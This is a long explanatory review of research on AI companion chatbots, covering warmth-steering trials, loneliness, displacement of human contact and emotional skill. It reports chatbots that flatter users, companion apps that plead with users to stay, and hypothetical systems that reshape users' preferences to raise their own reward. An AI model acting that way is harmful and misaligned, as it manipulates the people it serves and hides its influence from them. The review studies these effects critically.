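Longer sessions don't always mean happier users, even when users have no system 1 and the model makes that a reasonable assumption. A chatbot that takes ten messages to give advice another could give in two will have longer sessions, and a perfectly reflective user might sit through all ten because she needs the advice.

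People's judgements on reflection aren't always more reliable than their choices in the moment, though. People make New Year's resolutions to give up harmless things, and someone raised to think that needing comfort is weak might later disapprove of a chatbot for comforting her, even if it helped. A choice that she still endorses on reflection is better evidence of what is good for her than either the choice or the later judgement alone.

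### Products people use and wish did not exist

Social media provides the clearest measurements of people choosing something they would rather be without. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025; described further in *Product market traps in social media*, 2026). The students knew that the researchers might hold them to their answers.

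TikTok users would have paid $24 to have everyone taking part at their university, themselves included, quit the app together. Yet they wanted an average of $55 to quit alone, which the usual economic reasoning would count as $55 worth of benefit to them. For Instagram, the figures were $6 and $47. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, the main reason for staying was fear of missing out, named by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. For a maps app, which people don't generally use to keep up with friends, only 5% of respondents preferred a world without it.

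The result is less clear than the averages suggest. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its existence when money was involved, but only 33% said outright that they'd prefer a world without it. The sample was also all students.

The finding doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. Each student had a reason to stay because the others did, whereas the woman misses no social events by closing an app that only she and the company can see. A similar trap could conceivably form more slowly if her friends took their troubles to chatbots, got out of the habit of answering the phone at night, and so gave her less reason to ring them, but nobody has measured this. The method does carry over. The same person can give opposite answers to "what would we have to pay you to stop?" and "would you rather it had never existed?", and companies collect data that bear only on the first question.

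### Five strengths of friendliness

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which supplied several of the UK usage figures earlier, is the most direct test of whether an appealing chatbot is good for people. The researchers needed a model whose friendliness they could vary without changing its other traits.

As a language model processes a message, it turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues trained one extra list of numbers, called a steering vector, using thousands of pairs of replies in which one reply invited a relationship and the other avoided it. Adding this vector partway through the layers makes the model's replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder:

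$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \lambda v$$

*h* is the model's own numbers, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as its developer released it, and at 1 it showed humour, simulated emotion and claimed experiences it couldn't have had.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a change of style, such as "talk to me like we're close friends", models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

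The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five doses. They also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. People talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who started reached the last session. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

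The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| **How engaging the model was** | +7.4 |
| **How likeable it was** | +5.4 |
| **How helpful it was** | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| **Feeling understood by it** | +10.3 |
| **Sadness when the week's conversations ended** | +6.0 |
| **Intention to seek AI companionship in future** | +5.8 |
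| **Emotional health** | 0.00 SD |
| **Social health** | +0.04 SD (could be chance) |

In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people were tiring of the warm models and coming to like the cold ones at about the same rate. So a company that collects ratings on first sessions, as most do, will overestimate how much people keep enjoying a warm model.

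Sadness at the end of the week, the researchers' measure of separation distress, rose instead, by about 2 points a week on average and faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, and some of it may be the ordinary sadness of finishing something pleasant. In long human relationships, excitement also fades while attachment grows, but the sense of being understood usually grows too. In the trial it fell, more steeply with warmer models.

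People at the warmer doses were more inclined to seek AI companionship at the end of the month. Those who had discussed their emotions were also 7.5 points more inclined than those who had discussed policy. In the single-session study, neither difference was detectable a month later.

None of this improved people's scores on standard questionnaires about mood, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The estimate for emotional health is precise enough to rule out an average advantage for the warm models of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. Warm conversations did lift people's mood slightly more on the day, by 2.5 points out of 100, which counts as a small benefit if feeling good is what matters. That benefit shrank over the month.

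Talking about emotions left people very slightly worse off than talking about policy, which was the 0.06 SD difference mentioned earlier. Compared with the single-session group, people who discussed their emotions for a month were no worse, and people who discussed policy were somewhat better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity rather than direct harm. That comparison is shakier than the rest, because they didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. (The interval they print for the policy group's gain, 0.08 to 0.25 around an estimate of 0.09, is also lopsided enough to suggest a misprint.)

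Memory had no effect on people's health or on how much they liked the model, although they noticed it easily, rating the model's recall at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. One possible reason is that warmth already feels personal. Among people whose model remembered nothing, those with a warm model rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

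Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a person can come to want something more and more while liking it less, as some gamblers do.

Kirk and colleagues compared how each person's liking and wanting of the model changed over a month, fitting a trend line to each. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging the person found the model, and wanting by how sad the person was when the week's conversations ended. Both rose for 45.2% of people, which is roughly what the company's defence would predict, and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more without wanting it more, and the remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less.

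That last figure needs careful handling. The classification uses only the direction of each line, so a person whose liking slipped by a fraction of a point counts along with someone who had come to find the model tedious and dreaded losing it. Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a signal of dependency, and nobody diagnosed these people with anything. Many would also have shown the pattern with a cold model. To find the part that warmth was responsible for, the researchers calculated a "number needed to harm":

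$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{risk with exposure} - \text{risk without}}$$

For every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. Together with the published odds ratio, this implies rates of roughly 25% with warm models and 21% with cold ones. The number was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations compared with people who had neither, or rates of about 27% and 18%. This last comparison is the closest to the woman's evenings.

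Engagement and attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had another model score the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, a little over halfway from the unsteered model to the peak at 0.5. The trend may have changed since, and one reply to each prompt can't show how a model behaves over weeks.

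The trial has other limits. It used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model far smaller than the leading systems of the day, because the researchers needed access to the model's internal numbers. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, so warmth and flattery may both have contributed to the results. The participants were a cross-section of adults, so the average result could hide serious harm or real help to a few very lonely people. Comparing warm and cold models also can't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

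The trial's most important limit, for the company's defence, may be that the researchers paid people to come back. It measured what people said they wanted, not whether they would have opened the app unpaid. It does show that a design can increase people's attachment and their intention to seek more without improving their health over a month, so a company can't treat growing demand as proof of benefit.

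### Preferences that the product has changed

The trial supports the earlier worry that a chatbot can shape what its users want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes one version of this, "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what the user wants over many interactions, and the system then appears to be serving her wishes.

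Carroll, Foote and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that a system can gain by changing people even if it counts their satisfaction and not their minutes. Their character Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first one scores −100 by his original standards. Each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If leaving him alone scores 0, then *n* conspiracy theories score

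$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$$

If a system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, the total from converting him is positive from the third step onwards. The system will therefore convert him whenever it looks at least three steps ahead, even though Bob would have been appalled by this when he signed up.

Having AI systems follow people's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a therapy chatbot is trained on what its user, Charlie, wants at the start. It would encourage his unhealthy patterns of thought if he approved of them then, even if he was bound to question them later. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

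Changing what people want isn't sinister in itself. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to make children value fairness and public health campaigns try to make smokers want to stop. Most people would say that a woman who learned over two months to want to argue more calmly had changed for the better. But her being happy with the change now can't be what makes it good, because Bob is happy too.

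### What else could a company aim for?

One alternative is to ask people later. A rating given after two months would reflect some consequences that an immediate thumbs-up can't, such as whether the sisters are speaking. *RLHS (2025)* proposes replacing the wait with simulated hindsight, which helps only if the simulation gets the consequences right, and family quarrels are hard to predict.

Collecting ratings later may not, on its own, change which product wins. After twenty sessions, people in the UK trial still rated the warm models 4 points more engaging. Delayed ratings also reward a system for changing what users want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging, so the assistant does that, and she ends up sincerely content with fast food. Delayed ratings may also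 miss people who quit in disgust after a week.

Another possible target is what users endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran want developers to track how a system changes people's preferences over time, and to keep those changes within bounds that include reflective endorsement and protection against manipulation. Using this target respects the user more than using a questionnaire does, because she is judged by her own standard.

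It is also easy to corrupt, because people partly make up their preferences as they answer. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when told how many patients survived but not when told how many died, though the odds were identical. A company could ask the woman whether she values having someone to talk to at night, or whether she wants to spend an hour every night talking to software. If the chatbot leads the reflection, it may alter the standards she applies. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a more personal focus. It would be safer for someone outside the company to ask her, ideally before she becomes attached and again some months later.

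The third candidate is wellbeing, measured with health questionnaires like those in the trial. Flattery is less likely to improve these scores, but a system rewarded for them could still learn to improve them without improving users' wellbeing. It might coach users to describe themselves as coping, or lower their loneliness scores by persuading them to expect less of their friends. The company could also improve its average by making the app tedious for severely depressed users, so that they leave before the next survey. Effects on health are also small and slow, so training on them would need far more people and time than training on thumbs-up ratings.

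Someone would also have to choose the questionnaire, and that choice would depend heavily on their theory of wellbeing. Suppose the woman stops speaking to her sister and feels calmer for it. Her score would rise on a scale of mood but fall on one that counts the relatives she can turn to. The company has an interest in choosing whichever scale its product does better on. Psychologists could choose instead, but they disagree about wellbeing too. If a government chose, it would be deciding what its citizens ought to feel. Users could choose their own measures, but then the problem of influenced preferences returns.

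Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest a test that avoids choosing among a person's different standards. A system's behavior passes if every version of the person, before and after the influence, would find it at least as good as having no system at all. Help with a letter to her sister would probably pass, because the woman would be glad of it in both the first week and the ninth. Two months of nightly confiding might fail if the idea would have horrified her at the start. But the test gives every possible version of a person a veto. For Bob, nothing passes except leaving him alone, and a therapist who had to satisfy the patient's most frightened self as well as the recovered one might never be able to start.

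## Does AI support replace human contact?

Even if the woman's evenings with the chatbot make her feel less alone, her sister and friends might hear from her less. Relief is a fall in loneliness during or soon after a conversation with a chatbot. Displacement happens when the chatbot takes time, attention or requests for help that would otherwise have gone to other people. It is the part of substitution that concerns contact rather than ability. One evening can bring both relief and displacement, because someone who already feels better has less reason to ring anyone.

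### Relief after a conversation

Relief from loneliness is much easier to measure. Julian De Freitas, whose later audit found that companion apps sent messages pleading with users to stay, also ran some of the best experiments in the apps' favour. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had each participant spend 15 minutes on one of five activities: chatting with an AI companion, chatting with an AI companion posing as a human, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing.

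On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after people chatted with an AI and by 7.1 points after they chatted with a person, about 0.25 SD in each case. The 3-point fall after watching YouTube could be due to chance. People who did nothing ended up 4.9 points lonelier.

The finding that a chatbot relieves loneliness about as well as a person does comes from comparing groups of only 54 and 46 people. The researchers had recruited 601, but about half failed a comprehension check, mostly on one confusing question. The results were similar with those people included. The human partner was also a stranger doing a paid online task, so the finding is weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend.

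A later experiment with 1,381 people tested what caused the relief from loneliness. GPT-4 played a caring companion, an unemotional assistant and a very limited chatbot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change with the limited chatbot. People rated how heard and understood they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited chatbot. Warmth seems to account for most of the relief, although the limited chatbot was a weak comparison because it turned down nearly every request.

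De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment. In the chatbot group, the 314 people who finished chatted for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered a short daily survey. The chatbot group's average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 SD. But the relief doesn't seem to have built up. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among the chatbot users. By the next session, they were apparently about as lonely as people who had no chatbot.

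Over a longer period, contact with a person may reduce loneliness more than contact with an AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people who texted an AI companion every day had a smaller drop in loneliness than people who texted a peer whom the researchers had picked for them at random. The human pairs had first met briefly face to face, which may have given them an advantage, and it is unclear whether the AI companion remembered earlier conversations.

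De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt, but not whom they saw or called. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that AI support relieves loneliness, but they don't show whether it replaces human contact.

### A month of daily use

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day. After 21 days, among the 155 people who finished, there was no significant difference between the two groups in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about friendships, belonging and support) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

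A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$d_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With about 77 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.45 SD or larger. It would detect a true effect of 0.20 SD only about one time in four. The result therefore counts against large harms and large benefits, but not small ones.

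After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale). The difference had disappeared by the end of the study. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with others, which may be healthy, but it could also mean that the chatbot left people feeling a lack of company.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships. Their social health scores were no better, though, so they may have been crediting the chatbot with an improvement that hadn't happened. Four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using the app, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the word games. People assigned to use a companion may respond to it quite differently from people who seek one out.

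*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Over the month, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays, rather than the chatbot, could explain both changes.

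People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They also depended on the chatbot more. The coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for emotional dependence; Guingrich and Graziano describe the trial's effects on loneliness and socialising as small. But Fang and colleagues randomised only the voice and the topic, and people chose how long to use the chatbot. Someone who had a bad month could have talked to ChatGPT for longer because of it, so on this point the trial is no stronger evidence of cause than a survey would be.

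For the same amount of use, people randomly assigned to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier than people assigned to open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned to use voice were somewhat less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to use text, though this advantage shrank or disappeared with heavier use.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined this trial with data from ordinary ChatGPT users. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users, of whom 1,743 were among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode and the rest were a random sample of voice users. Average answers differed only slightly between the two groups. Very heavy use, such as the top tenth, was associated with signs of emotional dependence and less perceived socialising.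 A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so the averages may not reflect a few users who were doing badly. Another limitation is that the survey was a pop-up that users could ignore.

The UK trial that varied a model's warmth also found no effect on social health after a month. The month-long trials don't show that talking to a chatbot makes most people see less of others, but they were too short, and daily use was mostly too light, to rule this out for someone like the woman.

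### Enjoying people less without seeing them less

AI support could start to replace human contact by changing what people expect of each other, before they see each other any less. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in five preregistered studies of American adults, comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives.

The first study asked 228 people what kinds of support they wanted when they needed advice. They valued emotional support (0.77 SD) and recognition of their strengths (0.64 SD) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. They had no clear preference between the two for practical information. In the second study, 391 people discussed a real situation with one of the chatbots. The sycophantic one scored higher on the two kinds of support that people had wanted from friends and family, by 0.54 and 0.73 SD, but no higher on information.

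In the third study, 592 people named a person they would normally turn to, then talked the problem over with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected that making this person understand would take more effort (0.18 SD), and were more inclined to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). The second result is the more direct route to replacing human contact, because the woman may not ring a friend about the quarrel if she has already talked it through with a chatbot.

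The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about something they were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship. The chatbots were sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and a fourth group had no chatbot. These were the main differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups:

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
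|---|---|
| **Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice** | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale (0.19 SD) |
| **Satisfaction with social interactions** | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD lower) |
| **Time spent with other people** | No detectable difference (−0.03 SD) |
| **Feeling understood by other people** | No detectable difference (−0.08 SD) |
| **How much better other people understood them than the chatbot did** | 0.13 points against 0.56 |

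People in the sycophantic group saw others just as much but enjoyed it slightly less. This may be because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives (last row). That narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that a single conversation with a flattering chatbot turned users against people they had quarrelled with, which is another possible explanation for the lower satisfaction.

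The fall in satisfaction needs some caution. Satisfaction was a planned exploratory measure rather than one of the study's main tests. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction figures compare the two chatbots, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic one made people's social lives less satisfying or the neutral one made them more satisfying. The neutral chatbot was also unusually plain, because a second program removed any affirming language from its replies. Three weeks is too short to know whether people who enjoy company less will eventually seek less of it.

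In the fifth study, 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, for three exchanges each, and chose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. These weren't the people whose satisfaction had been lower, so the study doesn't show anyone knowingly accepting lower satisfaction. It does suggest that letting users choose a style won't do much to prevent it.

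### A year on Character.ai

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Regular use can therefore develop into a relationship, as it did for Vera, who began by asking about her dogs' calories.

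At the second survey, people who were more engaged with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The associations were weak. Someone one SD above average in intensity of use spent about 0.17 SD less time with other people, and each SD of time with people went with about 0.14 SD of wellbeing. The part of the link between chatbots and wellbeing that runs through human contact is the product of the two:

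$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02 \text{ SD}$$

This is consistent with displacement, as Zhang and colleagues say. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so nobody knows whether the heavy users had previously spent more time with other people. Someone whose friends have moved away will spend less time with them and may well talk to a chatbot more. Engagement at the start had no detectable direct link with wellbeing a year later. Continued engagement was associated with lower wellbeing, but unhappiness could be a reason people continued.

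Loneliness and chatbot use could each lead to the other. Folk and Dunn (2026) include both possibilities in the title of their *Psychological Science* paper, *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* Zhang and colleagues list it among the studies that link AI companions with outcomes such as greater loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, where they argue that observational studies can't separate the effects of AI from differences that users already had. To get around this, they took AI away from people who were used to having it.

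### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 SD. This effect is small, and would make the typical person in the two-week group less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. People also interacted in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt slightly more socially supported (0.10 SD). Emotional state, general wellbeing and time spent working did not detectably change.

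According to the abstract, people also spent significantly more time socialising. In the daily reports, the average difference between the groups was 0.13 SD and could be due to chance (p = 0.077), though the gap widened over time.

Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD. They also reported using AI less, but the usage records some participants shared showed no clear difference.

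Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or for two weeks, and people who expect to be more sociable may report that they were. If expectations explained the whole effect, though, they might have reported better moods too. Some of the effect may also come from spending less time on screens overall, since 9.2% of the written comments from the two-week group mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. The experiment included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who would find it hardest.

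### Why the findings seem to clash

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different things:

| Study | Length | Compared with | Loneliness or wellbeing | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | A short daily survey | Less lonely just after chatting | Not measured |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | No detectable difference | No detectable difference in social health |
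| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Lighter use of ChatGPT | Heavier users lonelier | Heavier users socialised less |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | A neutral chatbot | No detectable difference in mood | Same time, less satisfaction |
| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | Less engaged users | More engaged users had lower wellbeing | More engaged users saw people less |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days | One day without AI | Slightly less lonely without AI | More in-person contact without AI |

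Relief shows up within minutes, while displacement might take months. Suppose a conversation lowers the woman's loneliness by *r* points for the evening, but seeing less of other people raises her usual level by *g* points a day. If her usual level was *L*₀ when she began, then after the conversation on day *t* it is

$$L_t = L_0 + g\,t - r$$

If *r* is 6, close to what De Freitas and colleagues found, and *g* is 0.2, then after 30 days she ends each conversation as lonely as she was before she ever used the app. Surveys before and after each conversation would still show her loneliness falling by 6 points, and she would be right to say that the chatbot helped. Her usual level of loneliness would rise by only 1.4 points in a week, so a week-long experiment could miss the change. Nobody has measured *g*, which could be zero, or negative if the chatbot gave her the confidence to ring her sister.

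The comparison group matters just as much. An AI companion does much better than sitting alone for 15 minutes, but in a small trial it did not do detectably better than a crossword. None of these comparisons is right for everyone, because whether a chatbot displaces human contact depends on what the person would have done otherwise. If the woman would have watched television until midnight, an hour with the chatbot takes no time away from her friends.

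Surveys of people who chose to use an AI companion may find more loneliness among users because lonely people are more likely to choose one. If 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use a companion app, then 80 of the 160 users will be lonely. That is half the users, compared with 14% of non-users, even if the app has had no effect on anybody. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it doesn't account for later changes, such as a divorce.

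Finally, participants dropped out of every study, and not at random. In the week-long companion experiment, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the survey group. This may be because the daily chatbot sessions took much longer than the survey, but if some people left because they disliked the chatbot, the results would make it look better than it was. The ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues appears to be the four-week study mentioned earlier, which analysed only about half of the people who completed its first survey.

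Giving up AI had the opposite pattern. Of the people asked to give it up for two weeks, 86% finished the study, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who stood to earn a much smaller bonus. If the loneliest people in the one-day group left, the true benefit of giving up AI is larger than the published estimate, and if the least lonely left, it is smaller. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

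The year-long study had the highest dropout, keeping 37% of its participants, mainly because many had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Heavier users and people who had been happier at the start were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences statistically, but they couldn't correct for reasons they didn't know about. For example, heavy users who had since become very isolated, or happily busy, might have stopped answering surveys.

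The studies conflict less than they seem to. A warm chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening. There is no good evidence that the relief accumulates, and some evidence, mostly weak, that heavy use is associated with less human contact. The strongest evidence that AI reduces human contact among people who already use it comes from the experiment in which participants gave it up, and the effects were small.

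### Displacement without manipulation

Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of the people who gave up ChatGPT. About a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. So we can't learn much about AI companions from that experiment. Its results do suggest, though, that AI can reduce human contact without offering any affection.

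In their comments afterwards, 7.7% of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have got from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. But in 42.3% of the comments, people reported little or no change in their social lives. The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people build AI into more of their routines over time.

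AI assistants can spare people from asking each other things, as cookbooks and search engines already did, and few of us think those earlier tools wronged anybody. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this precedent, but point out that a general-purpose assistant can replace far more kinds of request. Many of those requests also give people a reason to talk. A woman who has fallen out with her sister might ring to ask how long their mother used to roast the lamb, because it is easier than ringing to apologise. If she asks a chatbot instead, she loses that excuse to call, even if the chatbot just gives her a sensible cooking time and doesn't flatter her or ask her to stay.

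## Does AI support build or weaken emotional skill?

The woman could see her friends as often as before and still become better or worse at handling a quarrel. To tell which, we need some idea of what handling a feeling involves.

### Regulating feelings, alone and with help

Emotion regulation is what people do to change which emotions they have, how strong those emotions are and how long they last. In the most influential model, from the psychologist James Gross, an emotion begins with a situation, and the person then attends to part of it, interprets it and responds. *Emotionally Intelligent People Use More High-Engagement and Less Low-Engagement Processes* lists five points at which a person can step in. The woman could avoid ringing her sister when both of them are tired, or suggest a walk instead of a family dinner. She could stop rereading the last text message. She could remind herself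 that her sister had been up all night with a sick child, which is called reappraisal. Or she could take a few slow breaths before answering. According to the model, stepping in early takes less effort and works better, but by the time she is typing at midnight, it is too late for the first two options.

*People with higher relationship satisfaction use more humor, valuing, and receptive listening* applies a later version of the model to couples. In this version, a person first notices that a feeling needs attention, then chooses a way to deal with it, and finally carries that out. A chatbot can easily take over the first two steps by telling the woman that she is more hurt than angry and suggesting that she write to her sister. If it also drafts the letter, she has very little left to practise.

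Needing help with feelings isn't a sign of poor emotional skill, though. *Mapping Interpersonal Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life* found that people tried to change another person's feelings in 36% of their social interactions and used the other person to manage their own in 25%. At least one of these happened in 44% of interactions.

How the help works matters more for skill. *The role of empathy in shared intentionality* distinguishes between relief that depends on the other person's response and relief that doesn't. The woman may feel better only because the reply was kind, in which case she will need another kind reply next time. But if she feels better because typing out the quarrel made her realise she was embarrassed, a notebook might have helped just as much. A mood rating at the end of the evening can't show which kind of relief she felt.

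Practice also seems to need correction. *IMBUE* (2024) had 86 people each rehearse two difficult conversations from their own lives with a language model, and randomly assigned them to receive feedback on what they wrote or to rehearse without it. After one session, mastery of skills such as describing the problem and asserting a request had risen by 17.6% with feedback and 0.1% without it, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The test came straight after training, so the gain may not have lasted. But if rehearsal without feedback taught people almost nothing, there is little reason to expect them to learn more by repeatedly describing a grievance to a chatbot that agrees with them.

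### The Flourish trial

Flourish is the wellness app that sent no manipulative goodbyes in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, discusses it with them and recommends an activity, such as writing in a journal or complimenting somebody. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions either to get the app or to wait for it. During the six-week trial, the researchers asked the students who got the app to use it at least two days a week.

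By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher on positive feelings than students without it. They also did slightly better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and "flourishing", a broad measure that covers meaning and relationships. The standardised coefficients for those trends were 0.03 to 0.05, and some of the difference came from the students without the app getting worse. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

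The statistical evidence is weaker than the list of benefits suggests. Six of the eight main outcomes showed a significant difference in trend, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 (a p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the app did nothing). But testing eight outcomes makes it more likely that some will appear significant by chance, and none of the six would remain significant under a standard correction for this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evidence for the gap in positive feelings at week six is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. It also helps that Cachia and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data.

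The two lead authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. Another author, De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it, which is also relevant to the audit in which Flourish did so well. The three authors who ran recruitment and data collection declared no conflicts of interest.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot, a therapy chatbot, is closer to treatment. Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth began developing it in 2019, and he and Michael Heinz led the trial, published in 2025. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 106 people with depression, anxiety or eating problems got the chatbot, and 104 with similar conditions did not.

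After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in users with anxiety. Those figures compare users with their own starting point, and depression often eases over two months anyway. Dartmouth reports a comparison with the control group only for users at risk of eating disorders, whose concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%, significantly more than the control group's. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* treats the trial as important early evidence and calls for larger trials that compare a chatbot with another form of help.

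People used Therabot for about six hours in all. They used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night, and Jacobson was surprised that they treated it almost like a friend. This could be a sign of good therapy, since trust in a therapist helps treatment work, or of the reliance that critics fear.

### Did anyone get more skilful?

We can't tell from either trial. The Therabot team measured symptoms, which might fall because people had learned to question gloomy thoughts or because a kind chatbot checked in on them every day. Cachia and colleagues came closer by using a resilience questionnaire, in which people rate how well they recover from hard times. They accurately describe the result as a greater *perceived* capacity to cope.

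Users in both trials also still had their chatbots at the final assessment. The Therabot team stopped prompting participants after four weeks, but participants could still start conversations for the next four, so the eight-week result doesn't measure how they managed without it.

In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a few users said they had become more aware of their emotions over time, while others mainly valued having somewhere to vent when nobody else was available. These accounts make it plausible that AI support builds emotional skill, but only testing users' abilities would confirm it.

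### Following advice and feeling no better

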